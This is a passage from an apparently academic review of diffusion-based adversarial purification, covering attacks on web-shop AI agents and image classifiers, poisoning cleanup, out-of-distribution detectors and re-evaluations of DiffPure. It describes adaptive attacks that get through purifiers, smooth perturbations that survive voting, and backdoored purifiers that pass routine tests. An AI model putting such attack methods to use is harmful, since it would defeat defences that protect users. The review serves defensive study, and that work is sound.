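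Part of the explanation is that a purifier can add much more noise, because its reverse process rebuilds the detail that the noise destroys. The light-noise filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas DC-4 adds at least 0.72, more than eleven times as much, with about the same loss on clean pages. The comparison also favours DC-4 because the attacks were built to survive the kinds of processing that the filters apply.

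This success is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than the text results are, because the product photos came from ImageNet. The page around them was unfamiliar, but the agent hardly depended on it, since purifying only the photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The purifier also protected the agent on the text photographs. Against attacks within the 8/255 budget, DC-4 kept 87.6% accuracy, compared with 22.8% without a defence.

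However, DC-4 did not restore the original photos. Some of the attacks were smooth changes in brightness and colour, and a median of 91% of their energy (squared length) remained after purification. A smooth change looks natural in a photograph, so the denoiser leaves it mostly unchanged, as it does fog. These attacks were also fragile, fooling the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages but on only 2 after ordinary web processing. A purifier can therefore defeat an attack by disturbing it slightly, without removing it.

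An attacker who knows the purifier can look for changes that survive this disturbance. When Lin and colleagues optimized their attacks through DC-4, its accuracy fell from 87.5% against the full set of earlier attacks to 57.5%. Accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. DC-4 still did much better than JPEG compression, but a stronger attack could lower its accuracy further.

### How the noise level decides

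The same diffusion model can preserve unfamiliar content at one noise level and replace it at another. At low noise, local patterns are enough to restore the image. At high noise, only the broad layout of the picture remains, so the network has to infer whole objects from the kinds it was trained on. This agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's finding that convolutional denoisers use larger neighbourhoods at higher noise levels.

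Lin and colleagues measured the effect on shop pages with a simpler purifier that applies one noise level to the whole page. The values of σ again come from DiffPure's schedule.

| Noise level t | σ | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
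| 0.4 | 2.03 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy under attack rises most between σ = 0.34 and 0.72, where the noise level passes that limit. Beyond t = 0.3, more noise lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked pages.

Text is more sensitive to purification. Two other purifiers in the study, which mostly used much lower noise levels than DC-4, lowered the second agent model's score on the text questions by only 2.1 and 0.1 points, compared with about 26.5 for DC-4. But on attacked shop pages, accuracy was only 30.0% and 18.3% with these purifiers, compared with 78.3% with DC-4. Lowering the noise to preserve unfamiliar content therefore also preserves the attack.

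Light noise also seems to preserve unfamiliar styles. Lin and colleagues ran one of these purifiers, DiffCAP, on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A general-purpose classifier still labelled 86.6% of the purified images correctly, and 80.4% when the inputs had been attacked.

DC-4 is designed to avoid the trade-off by adding more noise where it predicts the attack will matter. Using t = 0.2 everywhere instead made almost no difference to its results on shop pages. The extra noise falls on the parts of the image that the agent relies on, which are also the parts an attacker would change, so DC-4 cannot preserve the details the agent needs without also preserving the attack.

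### Extrapolation when models are combined

Extrapolation is harder when the model has to generate the unfamiliar image itself. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied whether diffusion models can generate new combinations of conditions they have learned separately. For example, a biologist may have images of untreated cells, of cells treated with drug 1 and of cells treated with drug 2, but none of cells that received both. If the drugs act independently, on separate parts of the process that produces the image, the missing distribution is

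p_both(x) ∝ p_1(x)·p_2(x)/p_0(x)

where p_0 is the distribution for untreated cells. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives its score:

s_both(x) = s_1(x) + s_2(x) − s_0(x)

This suggests combining the trained networks' outputs in the same way at every sampling step. That can go wrong because the formula holds for clean images but generally not for noisy ones, so the sampler follows the wrong score even if each network is perfect. In one Gaussian example, combining variances of 0.1 and 10 with equal weights should give a variance of about 0.2, but a deterministic sampler that uses this method gives 1.

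Recent methods correct this error by running many samples in parallel and reweighting them. The other source of error is the networks' learned scores, which can be badly wrong on typical images of the new combination because those images may be very rare under every distribution the networks trained on. Soiffer and colleagues found that the score error often dominates in such cases, and that reweighting made the samples even worse. They conjecture that in some realistic cases, no efficient change to the sampling procedure can solve the problem.

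Purifying an unfamiliar image is easier than generating one from pure noise, because the input already shows the unfamiliar combination of features. At moderate noise, the network only has to restore the detail. This would explain how an ImageNet model can preserve a line of text that it would be very unlikely to generate. The advantage shrinks as t* grows, because more noise leaves the network more of the image to fill in. Both tasks depend on score estimates in regions that were rare in training, and a small average error does not guarantee that the estimates there are accurate.

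### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A defender could instead try to detect unfamiliar inputs and handle them separately. The diffusion model's likelihood is unreliable for this because it can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Newer detectors use the model's learned score in other ways. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

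Heng and colleagues follow the deterministic path from an image to noise in ten steps. They record six numbers that describe the size of the network's predictions and how fast the predictions change along the path. They compare these numbers with those of images known to be familiar. The diffusion model does not have to be trained on the familiar images. With a model trained on CelebA, the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets was 0.931, against 0.501 for an untrained network.

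A low-cost alternative comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*. If s(x) is the score and κ(x) is minus the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, they compute

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖²/κ(x)

The numerator and denominator have the same average over draws from the distribution, so T should be close to 1 for typical images. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, T = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). This is near 0 at the dense centre, about 1 in the shell where the draws lie, and larger outside it. The test can therefore detect images whose density is too high as well as too low. In the image experiments, the test needs one network evaluation and one derivative calculation at each of two noise levels, while DiffPure needs at least 100 evaluations to purify an image.

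These detectors do much worse when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of different classes. Heng and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of only 0.590 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. A newer method from *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) needs only about 100 familiar images and averages 0.937 over the same 12 pairs, but it scores 0.547 on this pair.

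The detectors may also respond to something other than content, such as blur from resizing. Heng and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images and shrank CelebA images to the same size, which blurred only the CIFAR-10 images. Their ImageNet-based detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999, but the AUROC fell to 0.502 when both sets were equally blurred.

Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, showed that diffusion models predict noise of smaller magnitude for their training images than for new images from the same distribution, and used this to identify training images. If a defender calibrates the threshold on training images, a detector that flags inputs with large predicted noise will therefore raise too many false alarms on ordinary new images.

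### Whether a flag could guard a purifier

Suppose a defender accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar images, and the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector with an AUROC of 0.931 then catches about 67% of unfamiliar images, and one with an AUROC of 0.590 catches about 9%. The images it misses are mostly those that resemble the training data, which are also the easiest for a purifier to turn into a familiar class. If such an image belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know, any answer will be wrong, and purification may only make the wrong answer look more convincing. The detector therefore has to run on the input before purification.

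A purifier may not detect that an attacked input is unusual. One purifier that Lin and colleagues tested sets its noise level from a score-based estimate of how unusual the input is. When they added strong, smooth perturbations to product photos, its average noise level rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0793. A fixed level of 0.175 kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for the adaptive method, though both reduced performance on clean pages by the same amount.

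The defender also has to decide what to do with a flagged image. Sending it to a person or refusing to answer is safe but disruptive if unfamiliar inputs are common. Skipping purification, or purifying with less noise, would protect the image's content, but attackers could then make their images look unfamiliar to weaken the defence. Many unfamiliar inputs also need no special treatment. A detector calibrated on ImageNet photographs would probably flag most web pages, yet DC-4 lowered the agent's accuracy on them by only 3.0 points.

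## Whether the purifier's training data are the right reference

Premise 4 is that the classifier is accurate on the distribution p that the purifier samples from. Papers on purification usually call an image "clean" if nobody has attacked it and it comes from the same dataset as the purifier's training images. This makes the purifier's training data the standard for what an image should look like. That standard may be wrong if the classifier learned from different images, if users send kinds of images that the data barely cover, or if somebody has tampered with the data.

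### Purifiers and classifiers that learn from different images

Even when a purifier and a classifier are trained on the same photographs, they usually learn from different versions of them. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) points out that developers train classifiers on randomly recoloured, rotated and blended images so that the classifiers recognize unusual versions of each object. Developers of diffusion models mostly avoid this, because their models would then generate such images too. A purifier may therefore alter an image of an oddly coloured cat that the classifier would have recognized.

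To test this, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other images. Three diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured photographs as MAEP, Chen and Lu's own purifier, which is not a diffusion model. MAEP is trained to turn attacked images back into the originals, and it changes pictures less than DiffPure does. On ImageNet, MAEP's outputs typically differed from the originals by about 5 of the 256 brightness levels, and DiffPure's by about 14. But MAEP needs examples of attacks for training, and the attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that blurring and JPEG compression leave unattacked images nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes.

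Chen and Lu also paired classifiers with a DiffPure model trained on a different dataset, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which share no classes.

| Classifier and test images | Purifier's training data | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No purifier | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | No purifier | 81.7% | 0% |
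| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 40.0% |

Chen and Lu take the lower accuracy under attack as evidence that diffusion purifiers transfer poorly. More surprisingly, on unattacked images the mismatched purifiers barely lowered accuracy, while the matched ones lowered it a lot. In Chen and Lu's account, the mismatched purifiers should lower accuracy on these images, because a diffusion purifier pushes unfamiliar images towards the nearest training data.

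Perhaps a model trained on other classes has a weaker prior for these images, so it removes less of an attack but also changes the class less often. Lighter noise would produce the same pattern, so this explanation holds only if the noise level was the same in both cases. The accuracies with mismatched purifiers are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test on only a few hundred images, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

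DDA, the repair method that helped with corrupted photographs, shows a more extreme version of the same trade-off. In Chen and Lu's ImageNet tests, accuracy with DDA was 77.9% on unattacked images, only three points below the undefended classifier's, but 1.4% under attack.

### Content that denoising removes or invents

How much a change matters also depends on what the user needs from the image. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) placed an ImageNet-trained diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a network whose features serve many tasks. They added noise with σ up to about 2.0 to unattacked images and removed it in a single step.

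With the smallest version of DINOv2, classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%. Scores fell from 79.3 to 61.3 for outlining objects and from 84.5 to 62.0 for finding photographs of the same building. The error in estimating distances within a room rose by 44%, and by 57% with the largest version. In one example, a boat disappeared from the picture, and the network then found no object to outline.

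Denoising in one step blurs images, which may explain some of the damage. But an ordinary blur with a 13-pixel filter lowered classification accuracy by only 0.4 points, so blur is unlikely to explain all of it. With very light noise, performance on all four tasks barely changed, but the strongest attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%.

*Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) found similar problems with photographs carrying perturbations meant to stop others from training image generators on them. Some diffusion purifiers invented content, and others left visible artefacts. The paper suggests that a model trained on ImageNet may not suit images in general.

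### Adapting the classifier to denoised images

A defender can also train the classifier on the purifier's outputs. But some outputs no longer show the original object, and training on them teaches the classifier wrong labels. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, use the classifier to find these outputs. They work on denoised smoothing, which certifies an input's label by a vote over many noised and denoised copies of the input.

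They make several noised and denoised copies of each training image. They keep the copies that the classifier labels correctly and discard the rest, assuming the denoiser has invented content in them. If no copy passes, they keep the one with the highest score for the true label. They repeat the selection throughout training because the classifier gets better at recognizing denoised images.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy against perturbations of ℓ2 length 2.0 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) rose to 39.4%, from 29.5% for the best earlier denoised-smoothing method. At length 0.5, it rose only from 71.1% to 71.9%. Selecting copies does not account for the whole gain. Jang and colleagues also used a different classifier from the earlier method and added an adversarial loss, as in adversarial training, which they applied only to images whose copies all pass the test.

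Their experiments on CIFAR-10 separate these effects. The table gives certified accuracy under heavy noise (standard deviation 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1).

| Denoised copies used | Adversarial loss | Length 0 | Length 1.0 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 54.4% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| All | Only if every copy passes | 52.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Selected | Only if every copy passes | 48.1% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
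| Selected | On every image | 11.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Selecting copies raised accuracy by 1.3 points at length 1.0 and lowered it by 4.3 points at length 0. The adversarial loss helped more, but only when the classifier's output restricted it to images that survive denoising. Without that restriction, accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing.

The test cannot distinguish invented content from the classifier's own mistakes. The average certified length was 0.626 when Jang and colleagues kept the initial selection fixed and 0.783 when they updated it. This suggests many of the copies rejected at first still showed the right object. The method also needs the true label, so it cannot detect invented content in a user's image.

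*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) instead changes the purifier, using the classifier's confidence to steer each image towards the centre of a class. This does not require the true label, but if the classifier's initial prediction is wrong, steering could reinforce the error.

### Accuracy by class and demographic group

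Purification is likely to harm some groups more than others, because even a purifier with an exact score changes rare kinds of image more often than common ones, and trained models sometimes generate too few rare cases. Adversarial training, the main alternative defence, has a related problem. Amerehi and Healy cite work showing that it widens differences in accuracy between classes.

Very few papers seem to report purified accuracy by class or demographic group. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on celebrity portraits, where a large difference between groups would matter most, but they report the results by the attribute the classifier detects. For smiling, accuracy on unattacked portraits was 89.8% at t* = 0.4 and 87.6% at t* = 0.5. These averages would be much the same even if most of the errors fell on one small group of people.

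If a group makes up 1% of the test images and purification lowers its accuracy by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The usual tests are also too small to detect the group's drop. Nan and colleagues, for example, used 512 images per dataset, of which about five would belong to such a group. Even a CIFAR-10 class would have only about 51 images, and an accuracy near 80% measured on them would have a standard error of about 6 points.

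Purifying unattacked images takes much less compute than attacking a purifier, so a defender could compare each group's accuracy before and after purification on far more images. This would measure the harm to ordinary users, but not how well the defence protects each group.

### Planted patterns and altered purifiers

A model that reproduces its training distribution also reproduces any pattern planted in the data. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained image generators on datasets in which some images carried a planted mark and a wrong label. In one experiment, they marked 10% of the images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet and labelled them all "garbage truck". About half of the training images with that label then carried the mark (if the classes are equal in size), compared with 73% of the images the model generated for that label.

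The FID for the other labels barely changed, so a routine quality check could miss the problem. Stronger classifier-free guidance increased the share of marked images, so the exact figure may not apply to purifiers, which normally don't use guidance.

A purifier can also fail because somebody has deliberately altered the model. Many developers download a pretrained diffusion model because training one is expensive. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tampered model can pass the usual tests and still give almost no protection to inputs that carry a particular mark. On CIFAR-10, tampering lowered accuracy only from 89.2% to 89.0% on unattacked images and from 86.3% to 84.5% on ordinary attacked ones. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 length of 0.5 fell from 61.4% to 59.8% on unmarked images, but from 59.8% to 8.7%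 on marked ones.

A small average score error does not rule out such behaviour, because marked images almost never occur in unaltered data. Testing a downloaded purifier on ordinary and attacked images therefore cannot show that it is safe. The defender also needs to know who trained it and on what data.

### Using diffusion models to clean a poisoned training set

Other researchers use purification against poisoning attacks, in which somebody slips altered images into a classifier's training set. The trained classifier looks normal but makes errors the attacker chose, for example whenever a certain pattern appears. Purifying the whole training set beforehand may remove the alterations. *DataElixir* (2023) states the underlying assumption that the diffusion model represents the unpoisoned distribution, so it can restore ordinary features but not the planted ones. The method also purifies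 each image repeatedly and treats a change in its predicted label as a sign of poisoning.

In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested a diffusion model and an energy-based model, both trained on images outside the classifier's dataset. They trained the diffusion model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, because this improved purification, though it worsened generation. One attack planted a pattern in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, and the pattern later fooled an undefended classifier 44% of the time. Cleaning with the diffusion model reduced this to 1.6%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.0%. JPEG compression did about as well, with the attack succeeding 1.8% of the time and accuracy at 92.9%.

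The diffusion model had a clearer advantage on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. With JPEG compression, the attack succeeded 19% of the time on average and 92% of the time for the worst class. The diffusion model reduced these rates to 4.8% and 7.7%, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.4%. Accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet, from 65.2% to 50.5%, where the diffusion model was trained on a different collection of objects. With the energy-based model, it fell only to 63.3%.

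Bhat and colleagues also trained both models on data increasingly unlike CIFAR-10, including flowers and faces. Protection remained strong, but the classifier lost more accuracy with the diffusion model as the data became less similar. Chen and Lu found the opposite pattern, in which mismatched purifiers preserved accuracy but lost protection. However, Chen and Lu purified the test images for an existing classifier, whereas Bhat and colleagues trained a classifier on purified images and tested it on unpurified ones.

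Bhat and colleagues then poisoned the diffusion model's own training data in all classes at once. The table shows how well the model still cleaned a CIFAR-10 training set poisoned with changes of up to 8/255.

| Planted changes in the diffusion model's data | Classifier's ordinary accuracy | Attack success, average | Attack success, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 2.6% | 12.7% |
| Up to 8/255 | 89.0% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
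| Up to 16/255 | 88.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The contaminated models protected the classifier at least as well as clean ones, though with some loss of accuracy. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the models still learned the underlying clean distribution. The energy-based model was less reliable. When both its data and the classifier's contained changes of up to 16/255, average attack success was 17.7%, compared with 8.7% when its own data were clean.

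An exact sampler of the contaminated distribution would have failed this test. Suppose one training image in 10,000 carries a pattern that uses the full 8/255 budget. The purifier ran for 75 steps, which on the usual schedule means σ = 0.26. A noised image with the pattern then contains about 90 nats of evidence for it, while the pattern's rarity counts for only about 9 nats against it. An exact purifier would therefore almost always keep the pattern. The trained model probably removed it because it had not learned such a faint, rare detail. The purifier works here because it does not sample from its training distribution. That protection is unreliable, since Pan and colleagues' models did learn a more common mark.

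*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) cleaned whole training sets in a single denoising step. Light denoising greatly reduced the attacks' success, but strong denoising made the data much less useful for training, so adding more noise is not an easy solution.

A defender could train the purifier only on trusted images, but these may be scarce. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) criticizes earlier diffusion-based cleaners for needing a lot of extra clean data. *ECLIPSE* (2024) starts from a very small trusted set and enlarges it before training the diffusion model. A small set is easier to check for planted patterns but more likely to leave out rare kinds of image.

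*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned components instead of using a diffusion model. It reports attack success of at most 1.64% with 91–95% accuracy, and runs 50 times faster than diffusion methods. Cleaning a training set therefore may not require a model that can sample from the data distribution.

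## What attacks on purified classifiers reveal

If the purification argument were sound, an attacker would gain little from knowing everything about the purifier. Researchers have tested this most often with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy in this setting has fallen from about 71% to 46% as attacks improved, and to about 17% when the attacker knows the purifier's random draws. The experiments also show how purification protects a classifier, which the argument describes only in part.

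### DiffPure's accuracy under stronger attacks

Attacking a purified classifier requires the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input image, calculated back through the classifier and all 100 denoising steps. The standard method stores the network's internal values at every step, which takes an impractical amount of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps, and that the purifier's randomness changes them on every run.

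DiffPure's developers saved memory by computing gradients with the adjoint method, which solves another differential equation. According to Liu and Wei, they measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% using AutoAttack. Lee and Kim point out that adjoint gradients are exact in theory but depend in practice on a numerical solver. They instead computed gradients directly through a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under projected gradient descent averaged over random draws, accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct ones. The choice of attack also mattered, since accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack with the direct gradients.

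Poor gradients can make a harmful defence look useful. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, on a classifier with 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the attack used adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8%. When it used direct gradients, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without the defence.

Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient through all 100 steps by storing only a little at each step and recomputing the rest. Accuracy was 45.8% with 200 attack iterations and 20 random draws per iteration. It was 45.6% with twice as many draws and 46.2% with twice as many iterations, differences too small to be meaningful on 512 test images.

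*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who also knows the random noise that the purifier will use, so the purifier becomes a fixed function. Liu and Wei, a different group, give the resulting accuracy as 16.8%, and measured 23.7% in a similar test of their own.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Attacker knows the random draws | Robust accuracy |
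|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiffPure paper | Adjoint method | No | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Direct, shortened denoising | No | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact, all 100 steps | No | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei | Exact | Yes | 23.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | Yes | 16.8% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because both groups reimplemented DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network. But even the 46% figure reverses the comparison between purification and adversarial training. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a paper on a newer purifier, lists adversarially trained classifiers of the same design at 65% to 66%. DiffPure's original result was better than that, but its re-evaluated accuracy is about 20 points worse.

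### Why attackers average over random draws

A purifier adds fresh noise on every run, so an alteration that defeats it once may fail the next time. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws of the noise at each iteration to estimate the direction that raises the classifier's average error. This technique is called expectation over transformation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 69.0% when the attacker used one draw per iteration and 56.0% with ten. It fell to 48.9% with 20 draws and ten times as many iterations.

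Liu and Wei measured how much the best attack direction changes between sets of draws. They found alterations for two different sets, each known to the attacker. The cosine similarity between the two alterations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.08. An attack that averaged over 15 draws had a similarity of 0.17 with the best attack for the draws actually used.

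A simple model shows why averaging cannot close this gap. Suppose the best direction for each set of draws is the sum of a part common to all sets and an unrelated part of its own. If the best directions for two sets have a similarity of 0.08, the common part makes up 8% of each direction's squared length. Averaging cancels the unrelated parts, but even a perfect average, which leaves only the common part, would have a similarity of only √0.08 ≈ 0.28 with the best direction for any one set.

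*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all purifications can make an attack ineffective. Its attack concentrates on the most vulnerable purifications.

An attacker who knows the draws always has at least as good a chance as one who does not. Let e(δ, ξ) be 1 if the alteration δ fools the classifier when the purifier uses the draws ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

max_δ E_ξ[e(δ, ξ)] ≤ E_ξ[max_δ e(δ, ξ)]

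The attacker must choose δ before the draws are made on the left side, but after seeing them on the right. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of draws, and a different alteration defeats each one, but none defeats both. An attacker who knows the draws always succeeds, while one who doesn't know them succeeds half the time.

If the attacks in the table were the best possible and all targeted the same model, DiffPure's accuracy with secret draws would be between about 20% and 46%.

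### What purification does to an attacked image

Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Structural similarity, a measure of perceived likeness that is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

The final distance from the original image depends little on the attack. Random noise of about the same length, 1.00, led to almost the same final distance, 3.60. The purifier makes large changes of its own, so it brings an image closer to the original only if the image starts far enough away. Random noise of length 4.0 led to a final distance of 3.8, and noise of length 16.1 led to 9.3.

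One of Liu and Wei's experiments shows that the FID between purified and clean images predicts robustness poorly. When they ran the reverse process without adding noise first, the FID rose from 0.150 at step 20 to 0.201 at step 150, meaning that the purified images as a group became less like clean ones. Over the same range, accuracy against an attacker who knew the draws rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. (These FID values are much smaller than those for image generators because Liu and Wei used different network features from the usual ones.)

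The purifier's randomness affects the output far more than the attacker does. For a fixed input, the changes the purifier made under different random draws had an average correlation of 0.22. With the draws fixed, the changes it made to slightly different versions of an image had a correlation of 0.93. The random draws caused about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations, or about 13 times as much when measured as a distance.

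The purifier can spread images out or squeeze them together, depending on whether its noise varies from image to image. Liu and Wei purified slightly perturbed versions of one image. Before purification, the versions lay about 1.00 from their centre. After purification with fresh noise for each version, they lay 3.28 from their centre on average. When every version received the same noise, the average was 0.24.

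### Compression as a source of robustness

Liu and Wei call this squeezing compression and measure it by

CR = ‖f_ξ(x + η) − f_ξ(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f_ξ is the purifier with its random draws ξ fixed, x is the clean image and η is a small random perturbation. At DiffPure's noise level on CIFAR-10, the average compression rate was 0.23. To the classifier, an attack of 8/255 then looks like one of about 1.8/255 on the purified clean image.

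This gives a way to predict robustness when the attacker knows the draws. Liu and Wei measured the smallest alteration that makes the undefended classifier get each image wrong. The predicted accuracy is the share of images for which that alteration is larger than the compressed budget. They made one prediction from the original images and another from purified ones.

| Sampler, CIFAR-10 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
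|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added, random reverse process | 0.231 | 26.0–27.8% | 23.7% |
| No noise added, random reverse process | 0.195 | 40.9–45.3% | 34.9% |
| Noise added, deterministic reverse process | 0.281 | 10.2–10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the samplers correctly and are roughly the right size. Two of them are too high, probably because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less. The fit seems worse on ImageNet, where the compression rate of 0.147 predicts an accuracy of 42% to 46%, but an attack with only approximate gradients had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%.

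Nearly all the compression comes from the reverse process. When two nearby images receive the same noise, the learned score pushes both towards nearly the same point. The images converge mainly in directions where natural images vary little.

The earlier Gaussian example of the posterior also explains why the deterministic sampler protects less. If the data have standard deviation s along some direction, the random reverse process multiplies a shift in the input by s²/(s² + σ²). The deterministic process multiplies it by s/√(s² + σ²), which is larger. For s = 0.1 and DiffPure's σ of 0.34, 8% of the shift survives the random process and 28% survives the deterministic one. Randomness in the reverse process therefore lets the sampler replace input detail with new detail, which removes more of the attack even if the attacker knows every random draw.

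### Which premises the evidence contradicts

The increase in distance contradicts the idea that purification restores the original image. But it does not refute premise 2, because even an exact posterior sampler would replace the fine detail that the noise destroyed.

The FID results are evidence against the broader assumption that purified images are safe to classify because they follow the distribution of clean images. In one experiment, robustness increased while the purified images matched clean data less closely. How strongly the purifier compressed differences between inputs predicted robustness better than how realistic its outputs were as a group.

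Compression fits premise 3 fairly well, since the purifier removes the parts of an attack that natural images rarely contain. But premise 3 also requires the whole alteration to lie outside the data distribution, and enough of it often survives to change the label. More than half of CIFAR-10 images are misclassified under the best attacks when the draws are secret, compared with about one in ten without an attack. The argument must therefore fail at some step for many of these images, but the accuracy figures do not identify which. The learned score may be wrong for the attacked image, the alteration may be plausible under p, or the classifier may make a mistake on an image that p could produce.

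*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the failures of purification to the learned score. It proves that an attack on the whole system optimizes the distribution of reverse-process paths, and so steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The paper's notation gives the network different parameters for each input, but the weights never change. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes and does not show how often it succeeds. An attacker could steer an exact posterior sampler in the same way, so the theorem does not establish that score errors cause the failures.

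### Gradient errors and repeated attempts

Kassis and colleagues also found errors in earlier calculations of exact gradients. Some programs averaged over too few random draws. Others used different random noise in the backward pass than in the forward pass, or evaluated the network at slightly different noise levels because of rounding. Some purifiers use the original input throughout denoising, and earlier programs left this dependence out of the gradient.

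The last error matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing route, accuracy fell to between 26% and 28% under a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

With the corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 48.1% after only ten attack iterations, when the classifier saw one purified copy. This is close to the results of Lee and Kim and of Li and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues then purified the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack iterations, and counted the attack as successful if the classifier mislabelled any copy. DiffPure's accuracy by this standard was 17.2%. It had been 36.9% under the same kind of attack with the gradients from Wang and colleagues' program.

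This worst-case figure measures the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Someone sending spam or phishing messages may be able to submit the same image many times and needs only one success. But the test also counts random mistakes. If an image has a 0.2% chance of being mislabelled on each pass, the classifier has about an 86% chance of mislabelling it at least once over 1,000 independent passes, even if the attack has no effect. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues agree that worst-case testing understates robustness.

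They propose that defenders purify each image several times and combine the classifier's predictions by vote. With ten purified copies, DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255 and eight copies, voting raised accuracy from 12.1% to 29.7% for one classifier and from 21.1% to 32.8% for another.

Kassis and colleagues also reran the specialized attacks with corrected gradients. Under voting on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 38.3% against *DiffHammer* and 39.5% against both *DiffAttack* and the standard attack, a difference of three of the 256 test images. So the specialized attacks may mainly have compensated for faulty gradients.

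### Smooth alterations

Voting did not protect DiffPure from another kind of attack that Kassis and colleagues developed. Ordinary attacks change individual pixels sharply relative to their neighbours, and the purifier's noise covers much of this detail. The new attack makes smoother changes that span neighbouring pixels. It limits these changes using a learned measure of perceptual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel.

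On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was about 3%, even with a vote over 128 purified copies. On ImageNet it was 0% for all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help either, with CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.8%.

These results show that voting helps only against alterations that fail on most random draws. The purifier probably leaves the smooth alterations in these attacks mostly in place, as it did in the study of web-shop agents. The results are not directly comparable with the 39.5% above, because the attacker may change some pixels by more than 8/255.

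### Whether randomness is a real defence

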